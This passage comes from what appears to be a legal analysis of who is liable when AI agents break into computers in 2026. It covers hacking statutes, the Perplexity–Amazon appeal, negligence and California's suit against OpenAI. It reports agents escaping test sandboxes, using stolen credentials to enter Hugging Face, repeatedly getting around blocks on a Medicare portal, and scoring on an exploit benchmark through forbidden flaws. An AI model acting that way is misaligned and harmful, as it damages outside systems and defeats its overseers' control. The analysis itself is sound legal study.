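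American officials would also have a particular reason to be vague. If they declared that China was legally responsible for failing to control a company's agent, Australia could quote them the next time an American agent got into an Australian server. Washington would be unlikely to want that precedent, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the United States.

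## Do hacking laws reach an agent that nobody told to hack?

When Albanese sought advice on possible offences after the Medicare intrusion, Australia already had criminal laws about computers. Prosecutors in the 1970s and early 1980s often had none, so they tried to fit the misuse of computers into older offences such as theft and forgery. Two of their failures show that technology-neutral interpretation is limited because judges are more reluctant to extend an old rule to a new technology when the result is a criminal conviction.

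### Why hacking needed its own laws

Charles Lund, a doctoral student in Virginia, needed a computer for his dissertation, but his adviser had not arranged an account. He used other people's accounts and ran up charges that his university estimated at up to $26,000. A trial court convicted him of grand larceny. In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), the Supreme Court of Virginia overturned the conviction because larceny meant carrying away "goods and chattels", and nobody can carry away computer time. Lund had also taken printouts, but they were worth no more than scrap paper. Virginia's legislature changed the law the following year.

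In Britain, Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen used other people's passwords to get into Prestel, an early online information service, and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Hacking was not an offence at the time, so prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that the two men had made a "false instrument", which normally means something like a fake cheque, by entering the passwords. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, rejected this argument in *R v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), partly because the system held the passwords only for a moment before erasing them. The judges thought Parliament should decide whether to make such conduct a crime.

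The US Congress passed a narrow computer crime law in 1984 and expanded it into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1986. The British Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act in 1990. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention required countries that join it to outlaw access to computers "without right". The UN General Assembly adopted a global cybercrime convention in December 2024, and more than 60 countries signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. States can sign until the end of 2026, and the convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it.

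Both treaties require governments to criminalise access only when someone commits it intentionally. The Budapest Convention also requires its members to hold companies liable for crimes committed for their benefit, including crimes that a manager's poor supervision made possible, but a human must still have committed the crime. Governments may go further, but neither treaty requires them to punish a break-in that no person intended.

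### What the American offences require

The CFAA applies to "protected computers", which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet. It can cover computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications, so US prosecutors might be able to bring a case over the Medicare portal as well as Hugging Face. For most CFAA offences, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant had a particular state of mind about the access, and sometimes another about the harm.

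| Offence | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | Intentional | None required |
| Fraud, section 1030(a)(4) | Knowing | Intent to defraud |
| Damage by sending code, section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Access not required, but the person must knowingly send the code | Intentional |
| Reckless damage, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless |
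| Damage and loss, section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required |

Whether the access was authorised is a separate matter. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant had not broken the CFAA by looking up a licence plate in exchange for money, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. The Court asked whether the "gates" to the information were up or down for him. An appeals court has also held that collecting publicly available data is not unauthorised access, according to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a briefing by the American law firm Ropes & Gray.

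These cases help to distinguish between the incidents that OpenAI disclosed. Its agents probably did not violate the CFAA when they read public data belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They did bypass access controls at Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and unknown software flaws, and apparently at the Medicare portal, where the agent got around repeated blocks. In both cases the access was clearly unauthorised, but it is harder to establish that it was gained "intentionally", as the CFAA requires.

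### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to demonstrate how weak computer security was. The program, now known as the Morris worm, was supposed to check whether a computer already had a copy and leave it alone if it did. But administrators could have defeated it by making their machines give a false "yes", so Morris programmed the worm to ignore that answer one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres across the country.

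A jury convicted Morris under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. At the time, the offence covered anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors also had to prove he intended the loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the appeals court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Congress rewrote the damage offences in the 1990s, which produced the separate levels of fault in the table.

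After the attack on Hugging Face, Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the attack differed from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped the lab. The main difference is that Morris released the worm on an open network himself. He wrote it to enter other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws, though he didn't expect it to spread so fast. OpenAI told its agents to attack computers, but only the ones it had set up for the test.

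Morris did not pick each victim, but that did not help him in court. Someone who releases a program to break into strangers' computers intends the access, even without knowing who the strangers are. So OpenAI could not defend itself merely by pointing out that nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target. Its better defence is that nobody had chosen to attack any outside computer.

### The argument from recklessness

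Some lawyers think prosecutors could rely on the offence of reckless damage instead. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written for the law firm Ballard Spahr, argues that a prosecutor or a civil plaintiff could say that OpenAI recklessly disregarded a known risk. It points out that OpenAI ran highly capable models, asked them to exploit software flaws, reduced their safeguards and left them a restricted connection to the outside world.

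There is some evidence that the risk was known. A software developer's blog post, seldo's *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, reports that the paper introducing the ExploitGym test came out on 11 May, with OpenAI researchers among its sixteen authors. In the ExploitGym trials, GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden strings, but only 120 counted, because it had obtained the other 90 through flaws it wasn't supposed to use. This was a limited warning, since a model that solves an exercise the wrong way may still be working within it. The messages that a team at OpenAI saw in late May, some weeks before the attack, were a more specific warning.

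The legal news site Above the Law, in *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, nevertheless doubts that OpenAI was criminally reckless. It compares the test to a crash test in which engineers deliberately remove a car's brakes, and stresses that the company tried to contain the models. That was a fair reading in July, when OpenAI had only just admitted its part, but it is less convincing now that the company's own timeline shows the tests continued after staff had seen signs of trouble.

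But even a clear case of recklessness would not be enough. The offence applies to a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. Recklessness is sufficient only for the damage, so the access itself must be intentional. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's systems to look around, knowing that this might crash them, meets both requirements. A company that takes a foolish risk that its agents might break into a hospital does not, unless someone also intended the access.

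The statute's history makes it hard to read the first part more loosely. The 1984 law punished "knowing" access. Congress changed this to "intentional" in 1986, and the Senate committee explained that it wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. The last offence in the table also supports the stricter reading, because it requires proof that the person intended the access even though it requires no proof of fault about the damage.

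Cohen and colleagues cite two court decisions in support of their argument, *Morris* and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), but neither fills this gap. In *Bowen*, a car owner complained that a remote software update had caused damage the manufacturer did not intend, and the judge allowed the claim to go ahead. But Porsche meant to send the update, just as Morris meant his worm to enter other computers, so in both cases only the damage was unintended.

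Damage would be easier to prove. The CFAA defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system, and Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its servers after the attack. The offence of obtaining information does not require damage, and the agents obtained private data and credentials, but prosecutors would still need to prove that the access was intentional.

### Whose intent could count?

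The agent is the most obvious place to look for intent. Above the Law argues that the models certainly meant to get into Hugging Face's systems. It cites the scholars Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who think the law should judge intent by how a system functions, without asking whether it has a mind like ours. The agents' messages about "unauthorized" access fit this view well.

Hacking offences apply only to people and companies, so a prosecutor would have to hold the company responsible on the basis of the agent's intent. No rule of American criminal law clearly permits that. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe that AI systems act with a high degree of independence but are not legal persons, which strains doctrines designed around human minds. They propose a new legal fiction to address this problem, which suggests that existing doctrine does not resolve it.

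Courts could also reach odd results by looking at the agent's intent. Anthropic blamed its agents' intrusions on a configuration mistake that left test environments connected to the internet. According to Cohen and colleagues, the company had told the models that they had no internet access. If a model believed this, it may have thought the three real companies it attacked were part of an exercise. A court that relied on the model's state of mind might then excuse Anthropic because Anthropic had misinformed the model.

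An American company is usually criminally liable when an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. No one at OpenAI is known to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face, so there is no known crime by an employee for which the company could be liable. Calling the AI agent an employee would not help establish liability. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes a standard American summary of agency law, the law on people who act for others, which treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

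Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine the knowledge of a bank's employees, who each knew part of the information about a customer's unreported cash withdrawals. OpenAI's staff may also have known a good deal together about what the agents were doing. But judges have been much more cautious about combining what several employees thought to find an intent that none of them had.

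Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's briefing, discusses wilful blindness at length. Under this doctrine, a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth can count as knowing it. The Supreme Court explained in a 2011 patent case that the person must believe a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Someone who merely knows of a serious risk is reckless, not wilfully blind.

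On the public evidence, including employees' reported warnings about poor monitoring, OpenAI looks closer to reckless than wilfully blind. To prove wilful blindness, a prosecutor would need something like an email in which a manager tells staff not to read the agents' logs because of what they might find. Even that would prove only knowledge, and the offences that best fit the attack require intent.

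The analysis would change if someone had discovered the attack while it was happening. If an engineer had read the message board on 12 July, understood that the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers, and left them running to see how far they would get, a jury could easily conclude that from that moment the engineer intended the access to continue. Because the mental element depends on what people knew at the time, a developer that monitors its agents closely but fails to stop them is at greater risk of prosecution than one that doesn't look, and the doctrine of wilful blindness only partly corrects this.

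### The injunction against Perplexity

American judges have so far considered how the CFAA applies to AI agents mainly in a dispute about online shopping. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional feature, the Assistant. A user might ask the Assistant to buy running shoes on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click. As Ropes & Gray explain, all communication with Amazon comes from the user's own browser, not from Perplexity's servers.

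Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not welcome. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the CFAA, which also lets victims bring civil claims, and under a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before a trial. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that its customers' permission made no difference. She followed a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that had entered Facebook with users' permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes that case as meaning that a website can withdraw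 an outsider's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with the outsider. No court had previously applied this rule to AI agents.

Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems and destroy the Amazon data they had collected. The order was due to begin on 17 March, but Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that day that the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, had put it on hold before it took effect.

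The appeal judges heard the case in June. According to Stockopedia's account of the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers itself. Another judge, John Hinderaker, noted that Congress had not written the 1986 law with AI in mind, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

### The appeal

On 4 August 2026 the judges set the injunction aside without answering that question. They held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) includes extracts in which the judges noted that the CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, and that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions,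 but this did not amount to entering Amazon's servers.

The judges left the Power Ventures decision in place. They said the court in that case had assumed that the company gained access and had focused on whether Facebook authorised that access. They found a closer match in a lower court's decision about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to its users' computers. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but neither company's servers had contacted the website directly.

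They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had committed a federal crime, its customers might have helped commit it by asking the Assistant to shop for them. EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed the decision, arguing that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully newcomers. In a petition quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, Amazon complained that the ruling weakened owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents".

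Amazon filed that petition on 18 August, FindLaw reports, asking for a rehearing by a larger group of the court's judges. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal decided only whether Amazon deserved a temporary order, and the case has gone back to the lower court.

### What the ruling leaves open

The judges limited their decision, writing that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and that Perplexity might still be liable under other laws. They also left open whether a company with more control over an agent might itself be accessing a website's servers. Wu thinks this question will come up soon, because developers increasingly run agents on their own machines instead of on the user's. A test that depends on which computer sends the request could produce different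 results for two agents that do the same thing.

In comments included in McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, a professor of internet law, compares the case to one about a remote video recorder, in which the court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Goldman expects courts to look more closely at what AI companies do for their users and to decide that, beyond some point nobody can yet identify, the company is the one acting.

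For the attack on Hugging Face, the ruling helps prosecutors with one element of the offence. If the person who uses the tool is the one who gains access, that person is most obviously OpenAI, which was running the agents for its own purposes, on its own systems, with no outside customer involved. But the access must also be intentional, and the judges did not need to consider intent because they had decided that Perplexity gained no access. They also made it harder to rely on the agent's intent instead, because a tool that is not a person can hardly have the state of mind that the offence requires of a person.

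The ruling is harder to apply to a customer's agent that hacks without being told to. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that a man in Australia asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. If an American court treated the agent as the man's tool, the agent's access to the booking system would count as his. Whether that access was intentional would depend on what he meant by his request. He may have expected the agent to join a waiting list or refresh the page until someone cancelled.

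Alston & Bird puts cases like this between two easier ones. A user who tells an agent to hack has the necessary intent, while intent is very hard to prove when an agent does something no one could have expected. When the instruction is vague, the firm thinks a court might ask whether unauthorised access was a foreseeable result. That test seems too generous to the prosecution, since people foresee many things they don't intend. The argument would be much stronger against a user who had watched the same agent break into a booking system the week before.

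Two scholars have proposed tests based on agency law. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, argues that someone who borrows a password has the account holder's authorisation only while acting on that person's behalf, like an employee given the boss's house key to feed the pets. Wu would presume that an AI company shares its user's right of access unless the agent has stopped running the user's "errand" and begun to serve the company's own purposes.

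Both tests were designed for agents that start with valid access, as the Assistant did, not for agents that break in. In the Medicare case, the agent was still doing OpenAI's task, looking for the figures on skin medicines, when it got around the blocks. Wu's test would therefore give it the same right of access as OpenAI, which had none. That only confirms that the access was unauthorised, which nobody seriously disputes.

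### The executive order on enforcement

On 2 June 2026, about two weeks before the Medicare intrusion, President Donald Trump signed an order on AI and security. Most of it concerns cyber defence and early government access to new models. Section 4 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA, and laws on identity fraud and wire fraud, against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully, if someone then uses the data for a criminal or unlawful purpose.

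Cohen and colleagues warn that, because of the order and the summer's break-ins, companies may face criminal and civil exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may well make an investigation more likely, but a president cannot change what a statute forbids, and section 4 applies only to access that is already illegal. Its wording also suggests a person who uses AI for the purpose of breaking in. GTG-1002, the group that used Claude for espionage, fits that description far better than OpenAI does.

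### The same gap in Britain and Australia

In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the London law firm Mishcon de Reya considers whether British prosecutors could bring a case over a similar attack. A person commits the basic offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, only if they intend to secure access and know that it is unauthorised. As with the Morris worm, the intent need not be directed at a particular computer. But the firm thinks OpenAI does not appear to have had this intent, and sees a possible gap in the law where a company is only careless or reckless in releasing or containing a system that can do real harm.

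The British act does have offences that cover recklessness. Since 2008, section 3 has covered people who are reckless about whether they will impair a computer, and in 2015 Parliament added a more serious offence for acts that cause or risk serious damage, such as loss of life. As with the American offence of reckless damage, recklessness is enough only for the consequences, and the person must know that what they are doing to a computer is unauthorised. An engineer who starts an approved test in a sandbox does not know of any unauthorised act.

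Australian law, which matters most for the Medicare portal, has similar requirements. Under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, a person commits an offence only if they cause unauthorised access to restricted data, intend to cause it, and know that it is unauthorised. Unusually, though, an Australian court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company whose "corporate culture" encouraged, tolerated or led to the offence, even if no individual manager had that state of mind.

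This is probably the best route to a conviction in any of the three countries, though not an easy one. The code normally requires an employee, agent or officer of the company to carry out the forbidden act, and its drafters used "agent" to mean a person or firm acting for the company. A prosecutor would first have to persuade the court that OpenAI's staff caused the access by starting the model. The prosecutor would then need evidence that the company tolerated break-ins, a more serious accusation than failing to watch for them.

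## Who pays for the harm under civil law as it stands?

Prosecutors will find it hard to convict a company of hacking if no one there intended a break-in, but the victim may still be able to make the company pay, because most civil claims don't depend on intent. Victims are more likely to have trouble proving that someone was careless, or that they suffered a kind of loss that courts will compensate.

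### Negligence

Victims who have no contract with the company will usually rely on negligence. They have to prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

Duty is the easiest part to establish. Lawfare explains that American law already requires people and companies to take reasonable care not to injure others or damage their property. They owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so it doesn't matter that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI about the tests.

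American judges sometimes use a formula to decide whether someone was negligent. Judge Learned Hand set it out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Under the formula, a person who skips a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss it could prevent and P is the probability of that loss. Juries rarely see exact figures, but suppose a developer could isolate a test properly for $200,000, and this would cut the chance of a $5 million break-in from 10% to 1%. The precaution would prevent an expected loss of $450,000 (9% of $5 million), which is more than it costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent.

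There is already a good deal of evidence that OpenAI was careless. According to a lawsuit described in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), agents took administrator control of an internal software tool on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July and resumed its tests two days later. It had a legitimate reason to reduce the models' safeguards, but the law firm Vorys warns that deliberately reducing them may increase a company's legal exposure, because it shows that the company knew of the risk.

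OpenAI might reply that it was no less careful than its competitors. The evaluation organisation METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on instructions in the prompt, or on other AI systems that monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). But common practice is only evidence of reasonable care. In 1932 Hand and his colleagues held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather forecasts. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

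The claimant must also show that the harm was foreseeable. Courts generally ask about the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events, so Hugging Face would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the agents' route. Ryan Calo, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Lab, says proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", though that helps later victims more than the first ones.

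Carelessness is harder to prove when an agent causes the harm, because outsiders can't see why the agent acted as it did. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts may not need to know. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a judge can infer fault from that alone. English judges reasoned this way in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by who could not say what the workers had done wrong. The inference depends on knowing that barrels don't normally fall unless someone is careless. Nobody yet knows whether agents normally break into computers only when someone is careless. If the agents of careful developers also do so now and then, a break-in alone is weak evidence of carelessness.

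The claimant would then need the developer's logs. A civil claimant can get evidence more easily than a government trying to attribute a foreign cyber operation, because an American court can order the defendant to hand over relevant documents and make its staff answer questions under oath.

Causation is usually simpler. A defendant could argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain between the defendant's carelessness and the harm, as an unexpected crime by another person sometimes does. That argument is weak when the carelessness was a failure to contain an agent that might do exactly that. The defendant would do better to argue that the victim was careless too. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with leaked credentials, and a California jury could reduce Hugging Face's compensation if it blamed the company for the leak.

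The greatest obstacle for victims like Hugging Face and Services Australia is the type of loss they suffered. Courts seldom award compensation in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In 2015 a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost their customers. In 2019 California's Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover their losses in negligence. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, so it could argue that the agents damaged its property, though courts disagree about whether damage to data counts as property damage. Services Australia seems mainly to have lost staff time. Negligence law works best when an agent injures someone or breaks something, which most of the break-ins of 2026 did not do.

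### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* avoids most of these problems because it doesn't rely on negligence or seek compensation for a victim. Bonta makes two claims.

One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant oversight, while breaking its own internal policies and continuing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. He says that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

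The other claim is for public nuisance, a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. The traditional examples are blocking a highway and polluting a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers any computer connected to the internet, and that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from it. He cites other incidents, including one in which agents gained administrator access to critical OpenAI systems. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that some agents reached other organisations' employee records, including names, birth dates and addresses.

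These are allegations, and OpenAI's published timeline complicates at least one of them. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, but in the timeline OpenAI's own staff made the connection. OpenAI's monitoring looks poor either way, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He has good legal reasons to describe the attack as the company's failure rather than the agents' act. If he based the case on what the agents did, he would likely face a dispute over whether their conduct, or anything resembling intent on their part, can be attributed to OpenAI. By focusing on people's decisions about testing, monitoring and publicity, he can rely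 on ordinary evidence such as emails and internal policies. The claim about misleading statements could succeed even if no agent had reached Hugging Face.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta disputes that the effort was transparent, saying that the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Defendants in California normally have 30 days from receiving a lawsuit to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer is not due before mid-December.

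The nuisance claim is the more uncertain of the two. It has a strong precedent in California. In 2017 an appeals court there upheld an order against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes knowing it was dangerous, and they later agreed to pay $305 million. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend public nuisance law to the marketing of opioid painkillers, and overturned a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one private platform did not interfere with any public right, and that it has since fixed the tests. Bonta's best reply to both points is the figure of more than 80 incidents.

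Bonta wants an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the profits from the practices he considers unlawful, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalties depends on what counts as a violation. The maximum is $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if each of 80 incidents is one violation, but the total could be far larger if each misleading communication counts. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties counted this way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

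None of this money would automatically go to Hugging Face. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in June before the break-ins became public, goes further. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit seeks damages, names Altman personally, and has ten counts, including negligence and strict liability. But it is mainly about harm to people who use ChatGPT.

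### A law against blaming the AI

A non-profit law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had sued OpenAI in September over the same attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said it acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", had not. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST seeks no damages but wants court orders, including one forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering computers through its agents without authorisation. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

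LASST relies partly on AB 316, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. So in a negligence case, a company can't argue that the agent's decision broke the chain of causation, but the claimant must still prove that the company was careless.

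LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law, which applies to anyone who "knowingly" and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. AB 316 doesn't satisfy the knowledge requirement, so LASST's civil claim has the same problem as a criminal prosecution.

LASST must also show that it has lost money or property, because it is suing under the Unfair Competition Law. It says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to briefing officials and the public about the attack. This argument has some support in a 2023 ruling by California's Supreme Court, which held that a doctors' association could sue an insurer based on staff time it had spent countering the insurer's policy.

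### Product liability

A manufacturer that sells a defective product is often liable even if it was careful. California's courts led in developing this rule in the 1960s, reasoning that a manufacturer can spread the cost of accidents across all its customers, while an injured person may be unable to bear it. Both buyers and bystanders can claim. A claimant must prove that there was a product, that it was defective when it left the manufacturer, and that the defect caused an injury or damaged other property.

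American courts have not settled whether AI software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself sued the maker of a chatbot he had used. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) stresses the distinction between products and services in that case. The federal judge let the product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial or an appeal could test the judge's reasoning.

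Claimants have responded by combining legal theories. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a man sues OpenAI for both strict liability and negligence, alleging a faulty design and a failure to warn under each. A California judge has grouped several such cases as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so the state's courts may soon have to decide how the law classifies chatbots.

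Even if agents are products, it is difficult to say what makes one defective, because an agent that finds a way around a refused request may be showing the persistence its buyer paid for. California law helps claimants somewhat. Once they show that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer would then have to explain why its agent could, without asking anyone, use passwords it had found.

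Product liability would do little for the victims of the 2026 break-ins, because OpenAI's agents ran mostly on experimental models that the company had not sold or released. Someone harmed by an unreleased product normally has to prove negligence.

The European Union went further in 2024, when it adopted a revised Product Liability Directive that expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive directly addresses the difficulty of proving them when an agent is opaque. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, provided the claimant shows that the defect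 or link is likely.

But the directive compensates only individuals, not companies or governments. It covers death, injury (including recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, though not if the property or data is used only for professional purposes. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia could have claimed under it. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people suing over someone's carelessness with AI by letting courts order disclosure and presume that the carelessness had caused the AI's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on carelessness therefore still depend mainly on each member state's law.

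### Promises and trades made by software

Businesses used software to make statements and contracts long before they used AI agents. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother's death. It wrongly told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

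The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's argument, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, sees the decision as a possible precedent for a duty of care over companies' chatbots, but such tribunal decisions don't bind other courts. The tribunal also had no difficulty finding a duty of care in this case, because Moffatt was a customer who relied on what the chatbot told him.

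A German court decided a similar question in June 2026 and held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. According to Schneier, the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". If the decision stands, a company in Germany cannot treat text its AI composes as merely passing on what other websites say.

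*Quoine v. B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020, concerned contracts that no human had negotiated. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. On 19 April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off its market data, and B2C2's program used a price its programmer had set for such situations. The price was 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market price. Other customers' accounts automatically bought at that price, and Quoine reversed the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

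Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. A program doesn't know anything, so the judges considered what B2C2's programmer had known or believed from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The majority found that he had not been trying to exploit a mistake, and Quoine lost. Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

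The majority could look to the programmer's beliefs because the software was deterministic, meaning it always did the same thing in the same circumstances, and he had chosen the price himself. Nobody chooses an AI agent's responses in this way, so its programmers' beliefs may have no bearing on a particular trade. Mance's test would be easier to apply to agents because it does not depend on anyone having planned the result.

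These decisions largely settle that a company is responsible for the statements and deals it sets up software to make. They are less useful when an agent harms a stranger while doing something nobody asked for. The law of agency covers such harm when the worker is human, since an employer is normally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even by forbidden means. In 1862 an English court held a bus company liable for a driver who blocked a rival's bus against the company's express orders, because he was still doing its business. The agent in the Medicare case was likewise doing OpenAI's task when it got around the blocks. But this kind of liability depends on the employee having committed a wrong, which software cannot legally do.

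Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested a way around this in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI has no intentions, the law should judge what it does by objective standards and hold the people and companies behind it responsible. Courts can ask whether the conduct was reasonable, or treat the system as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions. Ayres and Balkin think a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a person with a machine. On this approach, a judge in the Medicare case could ask whether a human researcher who got around repeated blocks to reach closed files would have acted reasonably, and the answer is plainly no.

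This solution is attractive for civil claims because the victim would not need to know what OpenAI's staff knew. It would be much less acceptable in a criminal trial, where a conviction would rest on an intention that no one had. The comparison with a person can also mislead, since agents make some errors that no competent human would make and avoid others that people often make. Courts would have to decide whether a reasonable agent must be as careful as a person or as the best available software.

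### A fall on the stairs

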